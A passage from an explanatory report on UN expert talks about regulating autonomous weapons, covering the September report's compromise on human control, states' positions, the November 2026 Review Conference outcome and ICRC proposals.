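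The experts also discussed which weapons the text should cover. In another UN transcript, a delegation argued that what matters is who chooses the target, not the exact moment of the attack. In a UN transcript from the last day, the chair explained that the group understood an exception for a "specific group of targets" to mean a group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the system finds its own targets within it, the text covers the weapon. On that reading, the text would cover Wood's anti-tank weapon but probably not a Ukrainian drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot has selected, even if jamming makes it impossible to call off either attack.

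The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, Turkey had said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report requires control and human judgment and describes how people should exercise them. His summary, in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention whether anyone must be able to deactivate a weapon.

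Some states were disappointed with the compromise. According to a UN transcript, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand regretted that a late draft had dropped a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire weapons they could not use lawfully. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

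About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the existing laws of war, including the duties to protect civilians, still apply to autonomous weapons.

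The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to keep working towards a binding agreement. In a working paper before the September session, the ICRC (2026) had recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under such a ban, no autonomous weapon could lawfully target a man like the one Orwell spared. Mercy would still matter in attacks on tanks, because the crew might be climbing out to surrender.
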